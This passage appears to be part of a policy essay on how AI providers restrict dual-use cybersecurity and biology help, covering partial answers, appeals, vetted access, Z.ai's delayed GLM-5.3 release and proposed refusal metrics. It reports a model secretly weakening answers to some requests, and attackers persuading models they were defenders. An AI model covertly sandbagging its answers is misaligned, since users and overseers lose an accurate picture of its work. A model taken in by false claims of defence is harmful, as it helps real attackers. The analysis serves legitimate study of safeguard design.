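A partial answer from a capable model can be more useful than a full answer from a weaker one. Suppose the hospital engineer asks about a newly announced software flaw. A model could explain which versions it affects, how to install the fix and what traces an attacker would leave, but decline to write a working attack. The engineer can use this information to protect the servers that afternoon and doesn't need the attack.

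This design fails people whose job requires the missing part. A tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs the working attack, and a vaccine researcher may need the exact laboratory step that the model leaves out. It also does less to stop attackers than an outright refusal, because they can ask for the pieces separately and put them together.

Users also need to know when a restriction has made an answer worse. According to its system card, Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems. A developer could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that cause a visible switch to another model.

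Secretly weakening answers may produce fewer complaints and less switching than refusing openly, because people don't know they have lost anything. But an engineer who trusts a weakened answer could leave a server exposed, while a plain refusal would have sent the engineer elsewhere for help. Visible partial answers may not annoy users much. In Pasch's study of chatbot comparisons, answers that carried an ethical warning did about as well as normal ones.

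### Appealing against a refusal

Anyone using Claude can report a wrongly blocked request, and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the filters. Reporting may help later users, but it doesn't unblock the original request.

Approved security users have a better option because they can report a block to the company. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) pointed them to a form for suspected false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block, but its escalation instructions gave no deadline. OpenAI asks approved users to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short task description. Someone responding to an attack is unlikely to stop and write this up.

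Organisations and individuals who fail Anthropic's vetting can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Those who applied for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait. This seems sensible for people with urgent work, because a slow decision about writing exploits doesn't delay their malware analysis.

### Z.ai's temporary restriction

In August 2026 Z.ai, the developer of an open-weight model, also tried vetted access. It announced GLM-5.3, which was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model's sensitive exploit features. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance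 organisation Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week wait with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which indefinitely require organisations to register for their most capable security models. Z.ai's approach is easier for honest users without credentials, but also for attackers, because neither needs anyone's approval after the two weeks.

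Two weeks is enough time to fix some individual flaws. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, and it offered to scan projects for their maintainers, Axios reported. But two weeks is very little time to improve an organisation's defences. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to turn access into protection. At that rate, a given defender has about a 2% chance of finishing within two weeks.

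Z.ai kept one control after the release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. This might influence how a large cloud company runs the model, but it doesn't constrain a small hosting firm or a criminal with a private copy.

### Attackers also say they are defenders

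The strongest argument for strict vetting is that attackers pretend to be defenders. In recent AI-assisted breaches, attackers convinced models that their work was legitimate defense, according to AsiaOne. If a hosted model had trusted everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, Hugging Face would have got its analysis in July, but anyone else making the same claim would have got help too.

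Checking identity makes this lie harder to tell, but it doesn't reveal intent. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Their training did not make them safe users. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI tells applicants that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The provider therefore has to keep monitoring people after it approves them, and being able to do so is its main advantage over the developer of a downloaded model.

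Providers also disagree about who counts as a defender. OpenAI includes defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will repurpose the capability or pass it on. Government ties don't prove harmless intent, since the ChatGPT user who asked for help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister had links to Chinese law enforcement.

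Approved accounts are also worth stealing, so the companies require security keys and short-lived credentials. But small organisations find these precautions hardest to manage, so the requirements will also exclude some of the defenders who most need help.

Much of the effect of prescription monitoring seems to have come from the hassle of checking a database. If vetted access to AI also filters people mainly through hassle, it will discourage an overworked hospital engineer more than a criminal willing to put up with it. A requirement is easier to defend if it gives the provider useful information or protects the user's account.

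### What providers could publish

Providers could answer many of the open questions with data they already have. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* justifies charging for some blocked requests by saying that false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. Anthropic has evidently estimated these rates, but it gives no figures there. Separate rates for malware analysis, virology and other fields would be much more useful than an average across all users.

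Vetting could make those rates more reliable. When a company approves a malware analyst, it could check which of the analyst's requests its filters blocked in the previous month. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, since the company has now verified the person who sent them. The sample would omit people who never applied for vetting, but the company would rely less on another AI model to estimate who was honest.

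The next measurement is what people do after a block. A company can check its records to see whether they reword the request, accept the weaker model's answer, drop the task or cancel their subscription. If a filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off, the company can compare users whose requests scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. Their requests would be almost equally risky, so a difference in what they do next would probably be due to the block. Comparing blocked users with all other customers would be misleading, because people who ask about malware differ from those who ask for, say, recipes.

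Suppose that a month later 80% of users just below the cut-off are still customers, compared with 74% of those just above it. The block would then have driven away about 6% of users. The company could ask the people who left where they now do that work. If a third of the departures caused by the block were to open-weight models, the switching share would be about 2%. The survey should also include people who stayed, because some will have taken only the blocked task elsewhere and others will have given up on it, making them the equivalent of undertreated patients.

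A company that vets users for access could report how many people start an application, finish it and gain approval, and how long they typically wait. Breaking these figures down by country and size of organisation would show who is left out. The company could also report how many blocks its staff overturned on appeal and how long appeals took to decide.

The companies should also report how often they find misuse among approved users. OpenAI's Blue tier does not yet reduce refusals for approved individuals on its newest models. A provider that found almost no misuse among such individuals would have good reason to do so.
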